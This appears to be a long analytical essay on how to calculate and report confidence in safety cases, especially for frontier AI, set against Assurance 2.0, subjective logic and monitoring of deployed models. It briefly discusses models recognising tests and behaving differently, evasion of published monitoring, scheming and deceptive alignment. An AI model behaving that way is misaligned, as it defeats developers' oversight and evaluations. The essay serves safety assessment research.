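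In May 2026, Herd and colleagues proposed a semantics for whole arguments, which translates every part of an argument diagram into a calculation. Each supporting step needs two conditional opinions, one about the conclusion if the premise is true and one if it is false. Assumptions work the same way. Assessors can leave a claim conditional on its assumptions, or combine it with their opinion of those assumptions to get an unconditional result.

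Herd and colleagues' example is a small made-up argument about two hazards. Even when all the evidence is perfect, belief in the top-level claim is only 0.86, with an uncertainty of 0.14, because each step adds a little uncertainty. With more realistic evidence, belief is 0.74, disbelief 0.05 and uncertainty 0.21. The six supporting steps need twelve conditional opinions, and they used the same pair for every step. They acknowledge that eliciting real opinions gets harder as arguments grow, and that the method still lacks a systematic way to handle evidence from a shared source.

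### Updating confidence during operation

Opinions can come from counts, so new observations can update them while a system is in use. CUBICS, the August 2026 method by Herd and colleagues, keeps a separate count for each kind of situation. If a failure occurs and there is an 80% chance that it was raining at the time, the method adds 0.8 of a failure to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

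The researchers tested the idea on a program that detects people in road images. Overall it found 65% of them, with almost no uncertainty in that figure. In fog at dawn or dusk it found only 5 of 22, and the estimate for that situation is 25%. Changing the base rate from 0.1 to 0.9 moves this estimate from 22% to 28%, but barely changes the estimate for clear days, which is based on more than 4,000 cases. The beta distribution for fog lies mostly between roughly 10% and 44%. That range is below the overall 65%, so the program does perform worse in fog, even though there are few data. The method also has to recognise the situation correctly. When the researchers mislabelled some clear-day results as fog, the estimate for fog rose noticeably.

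Herd and Heinemann deliberately depart from Bayes' rule. They give a claim a safety performance indicator, which is a measurement with a threshold the system should not cross. For the cone detector, a frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. After every ten frames, the method adds the new counts to the opinion about the claim. It then moves some of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the belief that the indicator has been violated.

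The penalty makes the method react quickly to violations. Under ordinary Bayesian updating, ten violations in a row after 10,000 good frames would only lower the estimated success rate from 99.99% to 99.89%. Under Herd and Heinemann's rule, the belief that the indicator was violated is 10/12, or 83%, so most of the belief in the claim turns into disbelief at once. In their simulations, belief dropped after violations and recovered slowly.

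This makes sense for an alarm, since a sudden run of failures may mean that conditions have changed. But the result is no longer the degree of belief that the evidence supports. It also depends on the order of events, because a violation yesterday counts for more than one a month ago. An operator could use it to decide when to investigate, but shouldn't compare it with a 95% target for deployment. The simulation also provided the position of every cone, whereas a company that monitors a language model has to detect the failures first.

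### What each approach asks of the assessor

| Approach | What the assessor has to supply |
| --- | --- |
| Simple formulas | A probability for each claim at the bottom and a rule for each step |
| Bayesian network | A graph and a full table for every quantity (13 numbers in the software-testing example) |
| Dempster-Shafer theory | For each source, a mass for every set of answers that its evidence can't separate (up to seven sets for three answers), and a combination rule |
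| Subjective logic | An opinion and a base rate for each input, and two conditional opinions for each step |

Bloomfield and Rushby reject Dempster-Shafer theory and subjective logic for Assurance 2.0. They accept that such theories could plausibly help weigh evidence at the bottom of an argument, where they themselves use confirmation measures. Higher in the argument, they think the theories combine checking the logic, weighing objections and measuring strength in one calculation. Assurance 2.0 separates these tasks, so by the time anyone calculates a probability, no unresolved counterevidence should be left for "disbelief" to represent. They also take the large number of competing combination rules as a sign that the theory is unsettled.

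Those who use subjective logic want to show how much evidence lies behind a probability, which this procedure leaves out. A confidence of 0.8 in Assurance 2.0 looks the same whether it comes from thousands of observations or from one expert's guess, while an opinion in subjective logic shows the difference at every level of the argument. Herd and colleagues add that a single Bayesian network for a whole system is very hard to build and maintain, whereas engineers can assess and update opinions one component at a time. Ordinary probability can also represent uncertainty about a probability, by using a distribution, and Herd and Heinemann don't claim otherwise. They see the advantage of subjective logic as a standard way to carry that uncertainty through an argument.

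Bloomfield and Rushby's objection is convincing for a finished case. But many frontier AI cases still have open defeaters, and Assurance 2.0 would give them no number. An opinion with a large uncertainty would at least show where evidence is missing, as long as nobody reduces it to a single probability before the decision-maker sees it.

Barrett and colleagues applied only the simple formulas to frontier AI, for claims they assumed were independent and all necessary. They left arguments with several diverse lines of support for later work. The other approaches described here use examples from outside frontier AI. Bloomfield and Rushby's network and Littlewood and Wright's are idealised models of conventional software, and Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues built a network for nuclear plants in *Bayesian Belief Network Model for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*. The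 2026 work on subjective logic covers the made-up argument about hazards, the cone detector and the road images. The two detectors are machine-learning systems, but each does one narrow task for which researchers can count the right answers.

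## Do the calculated figures behave sensibly?

Researchers who propose a way to calculate confidence usually illustrate it with one worked example that gives a plausible result. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016, journal version 2017), Graydon and Holloway of NASA's Langley Research Center checked what happens when the example changes. They collected twelve techniques from fifteen papers. Five use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster-Shafer theory or something related, and one uses a weighted average.

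For each technique, they tried to reproduce the inventors' own example, then changed it in a way that should matter a great deal or should not matter at all. They kept the original weights and formulas wherever they could, so that nobody could blame the results on misuse. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve techniques. Two of the others had no example they could reproduce, and the last had an example that didn't lend itself to variants.

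Some techniques produce results that don't make sense. One rates the trustworthiness of a hazard list (a list of the dangerous states a system can get into) partly by whether there is information on the competence of the staff. Two engineers with a long record of incompetence can get top marks, because the record counts as information. Another technique gives identical results for two systems whose expected harm differs by a factor of about a million, because it treats the frequency of failures separately from their severity.

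Bloomfield and Rushby reply to three of the counterexamples and argue that their new method is not vulnerable to any of them.

### One weak claim among many

A technique by Ayoub and colleagues averages an assessor's ratings of how sufficient the evidence is for each claim. Graydon and Holloway applied it to the top-level claim that engineers had eliminated or sufficiently reduced all 21 hazards in a system. The ratings were 80% for twenty hazards and 81.5% for the last, so the average was 80.1%. They then supposed that the proof for one hazard showed nothing useful because someone had entered the wrong premises into a theorem prover. They cut that hazard's rating to 5%, but the average fell only to 76.5%. In another variant, operating records showed one hazard occurring far more often than the limit allowed, and the average was still 77.7%.

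If we read the ratings as probabilities, confidence that the engineers have dealt with *all* the hazards can't be more than 5%.

Bloomfield and Rushby agree that this is concerning, and that their own formulas are also not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. They answer that Assurance 2.0 assessors calculate confidence only after judging every claim to be true. A claim with 5% confidence would fail that judgement, and the assessors would stop and repair the case.

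That works for a claim at 5%, but not for one that only just passes. Suppose assessors accept any claim they hold with at least 90% confidence, and they are 99% confident that each of twenty hazards is under control and 90% confident about one more. Their average confidence is 98.6%, which leaves 1.4% doubt. The doubt about the claim that all 21 are under control is at least 10%, seven times as much. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the probabilities to expose such weakly supported claims, which a list of the individual figures would do but the average wouldn't.

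They also don't always follow their own rule. They recalculated the seven-day branch of the cyber-misuse argument using 48% confidence in detection. A claim that is more likely false than true would fail any sensible threshold, so by their own reasoning they should not have given the branch a figure, except to illustrate the arithmetic.

### Splitting a claim into ten

Suppose a claim rests on two subclaims, one held at 95% confidence and one at 50%. Their average is 72.5%. If we replace the strong subclaim with ten narrower ones, each also at 95%, the average rises to (10 × 95 + 50)/11, or 90.9%, although nothing about the system has changed.

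Bloomfield and Rushby use these figures to illustrate an objection that Graydon and Holloway make using hazards. Graydon and Holloway combine 19 of 21 hazards into one broad hazard, leaving three, including the one with the faulty proof. They report that confidence drops from 76.5% to 7.9% and that the technique now rejects the argument. The 7.9% seems to come from mistakenly dividing the sum of 80%, 5% and 81.5% by 21 instead of 3. The correct average is 55.5%, and with it the argument would still pass the test they used. But the objection stands, because confidence shouldn't fall by 21 percentage points just because someone regrouped the hazards.

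Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived. They say that arguments usually divide naturally, and that where there is a choice, confidence in the parts will change to compensate. Each tenth of a test campaign, for example, gives less confidence than the whole campaign.

Confidence in each part does fall, but not necessarily by the amount needed to keep the average the same. Suppose the strong subclaim rests on 3,000 tests without a failure. If we treat all failure rates as equally likely beforehand, these tests give about 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If each part has only a tenth of those tests, confidence in it is about 26%, and the new average is 28%. To keep the average at 72.5%, confidence in each part would have to be about 75%.

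For hazards, the confidence doesn't fall. If we are 95% confident that the engineers have dealt with all ten hazards in a group, we must be at least 95% confident about each of them. The average then can't be lower than 90.9%.

Bloomfield and Rushby's own formula for partitioned subclaims gives a better answer because it weights each area by its share of the total concern. If the strong subclaim has half the weight, each of its ten parts gets 5%, and the result stays at 72.5%. The problem is caused by equal weights, which Graydon and Holloway found in every example where the inventors gave weights for an argument over hazards. Reviewers should therefore ask where the weights came from and whether they changed when someone rearranged the argument.

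### Doubt about the hazard list

In 2012 Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng published a Bayesian network for the claim that a system is safe because its engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. With 90% confidence that the hazards are gone and 85% confidence that the list of hazards is complete, the network gives 89.460% confidence that the system is safe. Graydon and Holloway changed only the confidence that the list is complete. Raising it to 99.9% gave 89.996% confidence in safety, and lowering it to 0.1% gave 86.404%. An assessor who was almost certain that the list was incomplete would therefore still be 86% confident that the system was safe.

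One table in the network causes this. In it, a gap in the list matters only if more information about hazards is obtainable, and even then makes the premises only 20% less likely to be adequate. All three results fit the formula 0.9 × (1 − 0.04 × doubt about the list), so complete doubt removes only 4% of the confidence. The network's inventors called the table "very arbitrary" but gave the result to a thousandth of a percentage point.

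Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors who trusted a list so little would reject it before calculating anything. Their method would also multiply the 90% by the confidence in the list. In the original example this gives 76.5%, which they consider appropriate.

Multiplying does lower the result as the doubt grows, but as with other sideclaims, it treats the claim as certainly false if the condition fails. Here, the missing hazard might never arise, or another safeguard might cover it. The last column of the table assumes a 50% chance that the system is safe even if the list is incomplete.

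| Confidence that the list is complete | Network | Product | Safe half the time with an incomplete list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 90.0% | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% | 89.5% | 76.5% | 84.0% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% | 0.09% | 50.0% |

The network in effect sets this chance at 86.4%, and the product sets it at zero. Neither seems right for most systems, but an assessor who disagrees with the network's figure can at least change it. The product is a reasonable lower limit, but 0.09% doesn't mean that the system is almost certainly dangerous.

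### When every premise is good enough

Bloomfield and Rushby's replies rely heavily on the earlier judgment that every premise is good enough to count as true. That judgment needs its own threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that certainty is impossible and that people must balance confidence against cost. They add that this balance is often informal, "if stated at all", and they would lower some thresholds for less dangerous systems.

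The preface paradox shows why a threshold for each premise isn't enough. A writer has checked every statement in a long book and believes each one, but admits in the preface that the book surely contains a mistake, because long books nearly always do. It is reasonable for the writer to believe each statement and also to believe that they are not all true.

The same can happen in a safety case. Suppose that assessors accept any premise held with 95% confidence and that the doubts are independent. With 14 such premises, the chance that all of them are true is 49%, so at least one is probably false. The argument would still pass the logical check, because the assessors count every premise as true and the conclusion follows from them.

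This makes another of the counterexamples less convincing. One rule in a technique by Cyra and Górski in effect multiplies the confidences. Graydon and Holloway applied it to twenty hazards, with certainty about four, very high confidence about thirteen and high confidence about three. The result was very low confidence in safety, and they called it implausible that small doubts should grow so much. But small doubts do add up like this if they are independent and engineers must control every hazard.

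Graydon and Holloway's stronger complaint is that the same technique gives similarly low ratings to this system and to one where there is evidence that a hazard is *not* under control. A cut-off that rejected the second system would also reject the first, so the rating is of little use for deciding between them.

Bloomfield and Rushby do allow for residual doubts adding up. For example, when people have to judge an automated code checker's warnings by hand, ten minor doubts might be acceptable but a hundred would not be. Doubts about premises should add up in the same way, so a longer argument needs a stricter threshold for each premise.

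### False precision and vague words

Graydon and Holloway worry that people will trust a number more than a verbal judgment based on equally little evidence. If people do, a calculation that is no more accurate than ordinary review could do more harm. They don't dispute the probability theory behind the techniques.

Expressing probabilities in words has caused trouble too. An assessment written before the Bay of Pigs invasion, the failed American-backed landing in Cuba in 1961, used the phrase "fair chance", which people understood differently. Bloomfield and Rushby, who take the example from the statistician David Spiegelhalter, say the confusion contributed to the invasion's failure. They contrast it with the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical estimates despite the engineers' worries about the seals.

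With a percentage, readers of the Bay of Pigs assessment would have known what its writers meant, but not whether they were right. At Challenger, the main problem was that the estimates left out much of the uncertainty, which the engineers had described in words. Numbers are therefore better than words for communicating a judgment, but decision-makers also need to see the reasons for it and the objections to it.

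Fixed definitions for words help only a little. In a technique by Denney, Pai and Habli, "high" confidence means a probability between 60% and 80%, so an executive told that confidence in safety is high could face a 40% chance that the claim is false. A range is often better. For the hazard list, an assessor could replace 89.460% with "between 77% and 90%, depending on how much a missing hazard would matter".

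People who write and review safety cases seem to prefer qualitative methods to quantitative ones. For a 2025 study, Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners who had worked on real assurance cases. The practitioners mostly used review by colleagues, searches for defeaters and checklists. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the study also found scepticism that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number" and doubts that quantitative methods give trustworthy results. The sample is small, and although the interviews show why people don't use quantitative methods, they don't show whether those methods or review by colleagues are accurate.

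### How much work the calculations take

The practitioners also saw the extra work as a major barrier. Graydon and Holloway had already doubted that some techniques were feasible for a full-sized argument. One technique needs nine probabilities and a table for every step, and another needs at least 51 additional diagram elements for every piece of evidence.

In 2026 Diemert and Weber estimated how much work three methods require by modelling an argument as a regular tree and counting the decisions an assessor would have to make. In the worst case, the assessor makes every possible decision by hand. In the average case, software supplies default settings for four out of five steps. One of the methods, Certus, is their own, and lets assessors describe their belief in words such as "certain" or "sceptical". The table gives the results for an argument with about 350 parts, including 132 pieces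 of evidence.

| Method | Decisions, worst case | Decisions, average case | Hours, average case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian network | 971 | 480 | 14 |
| Dempster-Shafer theory | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |

A useful figure would easily justify two or three working days, but Diemert and Weber chose the timings by intuition and call the hours rough illustrations. They allow five minutes for each judgment about evidence, which accounts for 11 of the 14 hours for the Bayesian network. If each judgment took an hour, the total would be about 135 hours. Even an hour may be too little for frontier AI. The six outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case spent about four person-months on it and still declined to give numbers.

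The default settings save time but can bring back the earlier problem with equal weights. For the Bayesian network, Diemert and Weber assume that software divides influence equally among a claim's subclaims. Equal weights let an average rise from 72.5% to 90.9% when someone splits a claim, so assessors would have to check the defaults wherever the split is arbitrary. Diemert works for a company that sells assurance-case software, as the paper discloses.

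### Has anyone checked the figures against outcomes?

Graydon and Holloway found only two empirical assessments of the twelve techniques, and neither compared the figures with what later happened to real systems.

One was an experiment by Cyra and Górski with 31 master's students, who judged how strongly the premises of short arguments supported their conclusions. When the same student judged the same argument twice, the answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 steps on a scale of verbal ratings. The technique's ratings differed from the students' by 0.7 to 1.1 steps. It therefore matched the students' judgments almost as closely as the students matched their own, but Cyra and Górski had used the same data to tune the technique. The students' judgments may also have been wrong.

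The other was a survey of 21 safety experts who had watched a presentation about a technique. Thirteen agreed that the technique would lead to more accurate assessments, and eight were neutral. The experts had no data on its accuracy, so they were judging how promising it looked.

Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should rely on these techniques to decide whether a critical system may operate until there is strong, direct evidence that the results are trustworthy. Neither of the later works provides that evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby test their new method on worked examples and on the counterexamples, and Diemert and Weber estimate effort rather than accuracy.

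Comparing the calculated figures with outcomes could reveal large errors fairly quickly. If a method gives 95% confidence to claims that are true only 80% of the time, we would expect about ten of 50 such claims to be false, instead of two or three. Errors are much harder to detect when the stated doubt is small. If a method gives 99.9% confidence to claims that are true 99% of the time, there is a 61% chance that all 50 are true. Researchers would also need to know which claims were false. This is difficult because a system can be far more dangerous than estimated in its safety case and still run for years without an accident. Many safety cases are also confidential.

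Graydon and Holloway suggest two other tests that don't require accidents. Researchers could check whether different people who apply a method to the same argument get similar figures. They could also ask several teams to write their own arguments for the same system and compare the resulting figures. AI developers could run this second test now by giving each team the same model and the same test results. If one team's argument came out at 70% and another's at 95%, and reviewers found both arguments acceptable, the difference would come from how the teams wrote them, not from the model.

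## What is harder about systems without precedent?

Most safety cases draw on experience with similar systems. The maker of a new pump knows how earlier pumps failed and how often. A frontier AI developer has less evidence to rely on, for four reasons. Assessors disagree about which past cases to compare the model with, nobody can be sure that the list of dangers is complete, the model and its surroundings change while the safety case is in use, and the model may react to being assessed.

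### Which past cases count?

A base rate is how often something has happened in a set of past cases, called the reference class. An insurer estimates a driver's accident risk from other drivers in the same city, perhaps of the same age. The choice of class changes the result, but usually not by much.

The choice of reference class could determine how likely we think it is that a developer would take a dangerous model offline within a day. Suppose that companies acted within a day in 60 of 100 serious security breaches, but in only 3 of 20 cases where they suspected a danger that nobody had yet proved. The base rate is 60% in the first class and 15% in the second. A dangerous model could belong to either, and we can't determine which from the statistics.

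Records of AI incidents help only a little. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention rather than the most likely or most severe ones. They also contain nothing about kinds of harm that have not happened yet.

### Dangers missing from the list

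In a hazard and operability study, engineers go through a plant part by part and ask what would happen if flow stopped, or if pressure were higher or heat lower than intended. This works because the design states what each part should do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers discover what an AI model can do only after training it. They therefore have no comparable specification to check the model against.

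Published lists of AI risks help people find less obvious risks, but they can seem complete when they aren't. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' safety frameworks concentrate on what models can and tend to do, and pay less attention to how people use them and connect them to other systems. A developer could show that a model can't write malware but overlook the risk of a customer giving it control of a payment system.

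People also disagree about what belongs on the list of hazards. Feakins and colleagues give the example of goal misspecification, where developers train a model towards a goal that differs from the one they wanted. Does this count as a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, or only in a superintelligent model, and who should decide?

Two teams working separately could estimate how many hazards they both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The first team found two thirds of the second team's list. If it also found two thirds of all the hazards, there are 30 in total, and five are on neither list. The number missed is probably higher, because both teams tend to think of the same obvious hazards.

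### A case that goes out of date

Engineers usually assess one fixed version of a system. A company that builds a product on another developer's model may not control when that model changes, and so may be unable to keep using the version it assessed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* uses the CrowdStrike outage to show that a badly controlled update can cause a disaster even if the original product passed its checks.

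Developers freeze today's language models before evaluation, so the models don't learn from their conversations with users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) warns that this may not last. A model that kept learning after release would gradually become different from the one that was tested.

Withdrawing a model may not undo what it has already done. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, the fictional company RobotCorp uses an AI agent to write code for its robots. The safety case has to consider both growth in the agent's abilities during the period the claim covers and the code already in robots the company has sold.

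A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, which limits the confidence that any number of tests can give. A bridge, by contrast, bears the same load whether or not it is being inspected. People react to assessment too, so once a developer publishes what its monitoring looks for, attackers can try to avoid detection.

### Monitoring for attacks that nobody can describe

Barrett and colleagues ran into a circular problem when they tried to assess the part of the cyber-misuse case about novel attacks:

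1. The developer can't test for novel attacks, so the safety case relies on monitoring to detect them after release.
2. Monitoring may miss some of them, which leaves a residual doubt. Attackers used the Stuxnet worm and the Pegasus spyware for long periods before anyone noticed.
3. Assurance 2.0 lets a developer accept this doubt only after assessing its risk, which means estimating how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.
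4. To do that, the developer has to estimate the risk from attacks that nobody can describe, which is the problem it started with.

Barrett and colleagues add that Assurance 2.0 gives no method for this risk assessment. They also note that the assessor set out to judge an argument but, by the last step, has to estimate directly whether the system poses an unacceptable cyber risk.

Barrett and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that only the speed of detection was in doubt. Past attacks provide data on detection delays, but only for attacks that somebody noticed. If 90 of 100 known attacks were detected within a week, the rate of detection within a week appears to be 90%, but the true rate is 45% if another 100 attacks were never detected.

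A developer can make the argument less circular by testing its monitoring with attacks that the monitoring team hasn't seen before. Suppose an outside team secretly invents 20 attacks and the monitors catch them all. The 95% upper limit on the rate of missed attacks is then about 14%, provided that future attacks resemble these. We can't check whether these 20 resemble the attacks that only a more capable AI would think of, so part of the risk remains unknown.

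### Contextual doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts into three groups: doubts about whether the reasoning is deductive, doubts about the evidence, and doubts about steps that are logically valid but unsound where the system is used. Barrett and colleagues tentatively add contextual doubt, which comes from outside factors that significantly affect safety but that the developer can't control. For example, attackers might have AI tools that nobody else knows about. Barrett and colleagues relate this doubt to the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is supposed to work safely. These conditions might be motorways in daylight for a self-driving car, but they are much harder to write down for a general-purpose model.

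Assurance 2.0 could already treat such a doubt as one about a sideclaim, such as "attackers have no better tools than the ones in our tests". The new category is still useful because it calls for a different response. Work on the model can't settle what attackers will do next year, so the developer has to watch for changes and decide beforehand how to respond. Barrett and colleagues suggest monitoring the safety case in operation, and their checklist also recommends an adaptive monitoring plan for "unknown unknowns", but both depend on what monitoring can detect.

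### The argument against probabilities of catastrophe

Perhaps assessors shouldn't put a probability on a danger they can't describe. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes this argument about forecasts that AI will cause human extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who restricts the release of open models because of a probability therefore has to explain where the probability came from. They think that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways and that none of them works here.

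Forecasters have compared extinction from AI to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. We can't infer from any of these how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

AI risk depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and we have no theory of these that lets us extrapolate to unprecedented systems the way astronomers can for asteroids. Astronomers know how the frequency of impacts falls with size, so they can use thousands of small impacts to estimate the risk from an asteroid larger than any on record.

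Forecasters can estimate risks by judgement, but their estimates vary widely. In a tournament in late 2022, AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. Expert forecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures close to zero. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

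Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good track record may not be a reason to trust their estimate of extinction risk, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction, and ordinary scores hardly detect exaggerated estimates of rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives an estimate below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, showing reliably that the first is better would take around a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score and around a trillion with the Brier score.

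They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to enter the field, and logarithmic scoring sets no limit on the penalty for giving 0% to something that happens, so unsure forecasters have reason to choose a higher number. The scoring argument is weaker than it looks, because a forecaster who thinks 1 in a million and 1% equally plausible gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is also the right figure for calculating expected harm. That figure is too high only if the 1% had no good basis.

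### Replies from forecasters

Hickman (2024), who works for Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for unprecedented events can be useful for policy. Explicit forecasts about AI progress show who is consistently accurate, and Hickman wants policymakers to use them alongside scenario planning and qualitative predictions. A forecaster who writes "a serious risk" is much harder to hold to account than one who writes 5%. But this doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's question of whether skill at forecasting progress carries over to catastrophes.

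A reader of the original essay objected that uncertainty is a problem for both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but it's hard to see how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

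That objection seems right, because a government that won't state a probability still acts on a belief about the risk, even if it does nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that unique events can have probabilities in principle. Their stronger point is that a number given without an explanation shouldn't carry more weight than the opinion it came from.

### Does the argument apply to a single model?

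Narayanan and Kapoor limit their conclusion to public policy. They accept that forecasts may help companies make their own decisions, and that forecasts of AI milestones can be useful. Their argument therefore doesn't apply to a developer deciding whether to release a model, though a regulator who blocks the release would still owe the developer an explanation.

Safety cases also contain claims of very different kinds, and some have much better support than a forecast of extinction:

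| Claim | What an estimate could be based on |
| --- | --- |
| The model fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests | Thousands of tests on similar requests |
| The developer would take the model offline within a day | Decisions at other companies, and unannounced drills |
| No AI-enabled novel attack would cost more than $1 billion in a week | Past attacks, which people carried out without comparable AI |

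Developers can measure a forecaster's skill with rare events when those events are failures on ordinary requests, because tests can generate enough questions. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a very large number of questions is needed because they assume that their two forecasters answer different ones. If both forecasters answer the same questions, about 100,000 are enough with either score, or about 1,000 if every event has a true probability below 1%.

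The argument applies almost fully to the claim about novel attacks, and one such claim can make the overall figure very uncertain. Suppose a conclusion requires three independent subclaims to be true. Assessors have good grounds for 99% confidence in two of them, but can defend any figure from 50% to 99% for the third. Confidence in the conclusion is then between 49% and 97%, and more tests of the two well-supported subclaims would hardly narrow that range.

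When direct measurements are unavailable, an argument has to rely more on theory. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* applied its method to the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to test the method under extreme uncertainty. It concludes that theoretical arguments need supporting evidence even where nobody can measure the system itself. For novel attacks, an assessor could ask what evidence supports the theory that their damage would be limited, without first having to quantify that damage.

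### Narrower claims and expiry dates

A developer can avoid some of these problems by making a narrower claim. "This model is safe for summarising documents at one company, without internet access, until March" requires a shorter list of hazards than a claim about every possible use, and its reference class is clearer. But the narrower claim gives no assurance about anything outside its limits, so the developer has to enforce those limits.

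A claim can also become so narrow that it no longer matters. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% probability that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the Metaculus question defined intelligence by performance in exams. A safety claim such as "The model fails our eleven tests" has the same weakness.

An expiry date on a safety case helps developers deal with change. Suppose a developer starts with 95% confidence, and each month there is a 2% chance that something makes the argument wrong without anyone noticing. Confidence falls to 84% after six months and 75% after a year. To stay above 90%, the developer would have to review the case after about two and a half months. The 2% would be an estimate, which developers could base on how often they have had to correct earlier cases. A new version or a new tool should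 also trigger a review, because either can invalidate the case the day after it is signed.

### Safety cases that change during operation

A dynamic safety case uses measurements from the running system to check its claims. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) describes the idea for machines controlled by software, where a conventional safety case can become wrong or obsolete after release. In 2024 Cârlan and colleagues proposed a system for managing dynamic safety cases for frontier AI. Lee and colleagues build on that proposal by linking safety claims to live measurements. In their scheme, the developer's software updates the case after each round of testing, and a regulator or accredited outsider checks the new version. A registry keeps the approved versions so that auditors can trace what changed.

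The measurements are usually safety performance indicators. Herd and Heinemann distinguish lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, such as accidents, from leading indicators, which give earlier warning. For a language model, confirmed attacks would be a lagging indicator, and the share of dangerous requests that got past the safeguards in spot checks could be a leading one.

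Most monitoring systems report only whether something has broken a limit, as Herd and colleagues note, so the developer needs another method to turn the reports into a level of confidence. Herd and Heinemann's method raises confidence whenever an indicator stays within its limit. This would be risky for novel attacks, because there would also be no alerts if monitoring had missed every attack. If monitoring catches only 30% of attacks, a month with one attack still has a 70% chance of passing without an alert. A month without alerts therefore gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 in favour of "no attack", which would raise 50% confidence to only 59%.

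Monitoring the assumptions of a safety case is easier than looking for unknown harms. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes earlier systems for autonomous machines that check whether conditions still match what the designers assumed. If a safety case assumes that a model has no internet access, software can check this continuously, and a violation would give a clear reason to reopen the case even if no harm had occurred.

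Somebody still has to act on any warning that monitoring produces. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) praises a developer's commitment to update its safety cases if monitoring after release shows a need, but asks for more detail on what would make an update necessary. Without a threshold set beforehand, a company under commercial pressure could decide each time that the evidence wasn't strong enough.

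### Resilience and ranges

Barrett and colleagues suggest emphasizing resilience more when nobody can foresee the danger. The developer would then argue that the damage stays limited whatever the attack is. Releasing a model first to a small group of vetted customers limits how many people can misuse it. An independent authority with the power to order a shutdown would reduce doubt about whether executives would delay one.

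Relying on resilience replaces the question of how likely an unknown attack is with the question of how much harm it could do before people stop it. The second question is often easier to answer, but it still requires evidence, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that many AI safeguards are too new to have a record in real use. Resilience also works poorly against harm that is irreversible or happens too fast for anyone to respond.

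An assessor can express the remaining uncertainty with imprecise probabilities, which give the whole range of values that the evidence allows. Reporting "between 50% and 99%" is more honest than reporting 75%, which looks like a considered judgement. Subjective logic similarly gives uncertainty a separate value. However, that value mainly reflects how few observations there are, and Herd and Heinemann's method does not cover doubts about the prior and the choice of model. An assessor with thousands of irrelevant test results could therefore report very little uncertainty.

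Decision-makers can still choose between options when the range of probabilities is wide. Planners for climate and disaster risks use robust decision making, in which they compare options across many plausible futures and look for one that does acceptably well in all of them. Suppose a developer doesn't know whether its monitoring would catch 30% or 90% of novel attacks. It may find that a public release is acceptable only at 90%, while a release to vetted customers is acceptable at either figure. It can then choose the limited release without settling the probability. Ziosi and colleagues caution that such methods are largely untested for frontier AI.

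### What carries over from established safety engineering?

Feakins and colleagues think AI developers can borrow a good deal from older industries, mostly ways of organising the work. They recommend starting the safety case earlier and keeping a hazard log, which lists every known hazard and can record who will deal with each one. Developers already publish much of the material for such a log in their test results and system cards.

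Feakins and colleagues illustrate the process with a model that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The developer can't remove all the relevant knowledge from the training data, so it trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because this works imperfectly, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before answering. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risks, including side effects such as the model flattering its users more.

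They also see a use for safety integrity levels, which set stricter requirements for functions that must reduce more risk. The capability and security levels in AI developers' frameworks look similar, but each company writes its own.

Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods to transfer less well to frontier AI. Mathematical proofs of correctness are already hard to use on fairly modest software, and large neural networks are far more complex. The methods they recommend would help a developer keep its safety case up to date and make someone responsible for each remaining doubt, but wouldn't supply a missing base rate or show that the hazard log is complete. The paper's example argument covers two hazardous events, weapons capabilities and deceptive alignment (a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals).

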